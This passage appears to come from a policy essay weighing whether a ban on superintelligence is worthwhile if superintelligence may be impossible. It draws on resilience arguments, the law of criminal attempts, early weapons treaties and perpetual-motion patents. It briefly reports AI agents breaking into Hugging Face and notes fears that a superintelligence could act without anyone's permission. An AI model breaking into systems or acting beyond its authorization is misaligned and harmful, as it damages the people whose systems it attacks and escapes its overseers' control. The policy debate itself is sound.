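Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the Statement futile for the opposite reason, that nobody can stop superintelligence. It predicts that research would move to less regulated countries and to criminals. An opponent of a ban cannot consistently argue both that superintelligence is impossible and that criminals will build it if it's illegal.

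### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

People who call the ban pointless usually mean that it would use up attention that other problems need more. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that focusing on it could divert resources from more certain problems with AI. It also warned that this focus could lead to risky policies and exclude important voices from the debate. Marcus similarly complains that the Sanders-Casar bill concentrates on hypothetical future risks and neglects current ones.

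Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative, which they call resilience: a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they give the example of computer worms, which spread through networks and have done billions of dollars' worth of damage. Companies responded by rewarding people who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing repairs. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to fix their own systems.

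Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures protect people whether an attacker learned the method from an AI model, a website or a textbook, and they don't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. In their 2025 essay, they say that policies should be helpful, "or at least not harmful", if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers pass this test. A ban triggered by superintelligence itself comes close to passing, but a ban triggered by proxies fails unless it prevents enough other harm.

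They also think limits on who can have powerful AI would be very hard to enforce. Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs rare materials. AI has no equivalent material, and they say freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would need more and more power over what companies and researchers may publish. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, the controls could fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

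Tegmark answers that people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them. They invented fire before fire engines and cars before seat belts, he says, but no government waits for private citizens to misuse hydrogen bombs before restricting them. He puts superintelligence in the same category as hydrogen bombs. If superintelligence is impossible, his argument is much weaker, and resilience becomes the better choice for most of the remaining risks. A sceptic therefore has good reason to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about priorities.

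But they also favour more competition and the open release of models, which they acknowledge might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can't take back a model it has already released to everyone, though, so the chance that superintelligence is possible matters even to this programme.

The complaint about diversion also depends on what legislators would do if they weren't working on a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government has done little about resilience, even where people on both sides agree, as on audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame slow and divided government. They wrote this months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so the bill can't have caused the neglect. Dropping the bill might free some time in Congress without leading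 to more work on resilience, such as inspecting hospitals' computers.

Many sceptics want some controls anyway. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems. Tegmark's licensing plan would do much the same.

### What failed attempts might produce

Supporters of a ban can reply that companies are trying to build superintelligence, whatever sceptics think of their chances. Scher and colleagues note that many laboratories have said they aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, who describes the companies as racing toward AI "designed to replace people".

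An announced goal isn't evidence that anyone can reach it. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn cheap metals into gold, which no chemical method can do. But in 1669 one of them, Hennig Brand, boiled down urine while trying to make gold and discovered phosphorus, which is poisonous, catches fire in air and later became an ingredient of incendiary bombs. A law against his experiments would have helped prevent fires, even though no law was needed to stop him from making gold.

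AI companies could likewise fail to build a superintelligence but still build something dangerous. Even if machines can never outperform people at essentially all tasks, they may become far better than people at hacking or designing pathogens. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 despite having weaknesses that no superintelligence would have.

This changes the worked case. A ban triggered by proxies would restrict some of these systems even if superintelligence is impossible. Suppose it averts 15 units of harm from them. The condition becomes

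$$500p+15>20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.01$$

If the ban averted more than 20 units of such harm, it would be worthwhile even if the probability of superintelligence were zero. The proxies that make a ban burdensome in a sceptic's view can therefore also make it useful.

A sceptic can fairly answer that a law against dangerous hacking systems should target those systems directly. Such a law could base its limits on the damage the systems do, without restricting research that is dangerous only if it leads to superintelligence. On that view, the Sanders-Casar bill combines a useful law with an unnecessary one, and legislators could pass only the useful part.

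### Attempting an impossible crime

Criminal law often punishes people for trying to do something they could not have done. Courts in most countries would convict a pickpocket of attempted theft even if the pocket he reached into was empty.

Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, guilt for an attempt depends on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. Someone is guilty if they intend to commit a crime and take a substantial step towards it, even if a fact they didn't know about made success impossible. The step must also strongly support the conclusion that they had that intention. If a company advertised its plan to build a superintelligence, its intention would be easy to prove.

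Parliament adopted a similar rule for England and Wales in the Criminal Attempts Act 1981. The defendant must do something "more than merely preparatory", and can be guilty even if the facts make the crime impossible. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest court, nearly undid this rule by acquitting a woman who had bought a video recorder that she wrongly believed was stolen.

The House of Lords corrected itself a year later in *R v Shivpuri*. Pyare Shivpuri handled packages that he believed contained heroin or cannabis, but they held only snuff or similar harmless plant material. The judges upheld his conviction for an attempted drugs offence and overruled their decision about the video recorder.

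By the same reasoning, a court could convict engineers of attempting to build a superintelligence even if nobody can build one, but much would depend on what the engineers believed. Suppose two engineers write the same program. One is sure that it will become superintelligent, and the other thinks the idea is absurd and is working for the salary. The first intends to commit the crime, while the second probably doesn't. A law that relied on attempts alone would mainly punish people who believed the warnings and would often miss those who ignored them.

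American federal law has no general offence of attempt, so Congress has to cover attempts one crime at a time. A ban could avoid the issue by prohibiting the *development* of superintelligence, if courts took that to include unfinished projects. It could also rely on precursor traits, which a system has or lacks regardless of what its builders believe.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because smuggling heroin is possible. Shivpuri's packages contained none, but the next package might have, and punishing him could deter people who would otherwise succeed. If superintelligence is impossible for everyone, no later attempt to build it will succeed, so the only good reason to punish an attempt is that the attempt itself is dangerous.

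Section 5.05 of the Model Penal Code lets a court reduce a charge of attempted crime, or in extreme cases dismiss it, if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the defendant was a danger to the public. The usual example is a man who tries to kill an enemy by sticking pins in a doll. A judge who was convinced that superintelligence is impossible might treat an AI company the same way, but not if the company's failed project could still endanger the public, for example by shutting down a hospital.

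If "superintelligence" had no meaning at all, the law of attempts wouldn't help, because a prosecutor has to say what the defendant was trying to do.

### Bans that came early

Governments have sometimes banned weapons before armies made much use of them. The closest comparison is the 1977 convention on environmental modification, which forbids countries to use natural processes as weapons if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Its negotiators gave earthquakes, tsunamis and changes to ocean currents as examples, most of which armies could not cause on demand then and still cannot. They also defined the vague terms, agreeing, for example, that "widespread" meant covering several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant continuing for months or about a season.

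Countries that thought earthquake weapons were impossible lost nothing by joining the convention, because it bans the hostile act itself and explicitly allows peaceful uses. For earthquake weapons, it therefore belongs in the table's cell for bans with no downside.

A ban on superintelligence could not copy the convention, however, because the convention prohibits hostile use and leaves research and development alone. That is reasonable for a weapon that does nothing until somebody uses it, but supporters of the ban fear that a superintelligence might act without anyone's permission. The convention was also only partly a precaution against imaginary weapons, because the United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia between 1967 and 1972 to make rain fall on enemy supply routes.

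The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons came closer to banning a technology just before it spread. It forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Everyone knew such weapons were possible, and a Chinese manufacturer had already shown one at arms fairs that year. The protocol is therefore a precedent for acting early, but not for banning something that may be impossible.

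The ban on blinding lasers was also easier to agree on. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, because the protocol accepts that such equipment may blind people by accident. The Future of Life Institute hopes to draw a similar line between superintelligence and controllable AI tools. But a laser's purpose is usually clear from its design, while one AI model can write software, do research and break into computers. And no army expected blinding lasers to bring anything like the wealth and power that AI companies expect from superintelligence.

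### Machines that nobody bans

When governments consider a device impossible, they tend to deny it review or a patent rather than ban it. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, because people were ruining themselves on projects that could not work, but it didn't ask the king to forbid the machines. The British patent office today refuses patents on machines that clearly contradict established physical laws. The US patent office seldom asks inventors for a working model, but it may ask for one if an application describes perpetual motion.

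In the 1980s the inventor Joseph Newman sued the US patent office for refusing to patent a device that he said produced more energy than it used. The National Bureau of Standards tested the device and found that it produced less. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1989, but Newman remained free to build his machines.

Perpetual motion is a weak comparison for superintelligence. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is impossible might use it to argue that governments should ignore superintelligence until somebody demonstrates it. But perpetual motion contradicts laws of physics that experiments have confirmed for well over a century. No law of comparable standing rules out superintelligence, and AI systems have already passed the best humans in some difficult fields. A failed attempt at superintelligence could also still produce a system that is very good at hacking, whereas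 a failed perpetual-motion machine just slows down and stops.

The third weakness is the demand for a demonstration. If a patent examiner wrongly rejects a machine, its inventor can bring a working model to court and win the case. A government that wrongly dismissed superintelligence would also learn of its mistake from a working system, but by then a ban could no longer prevent that system from being built.
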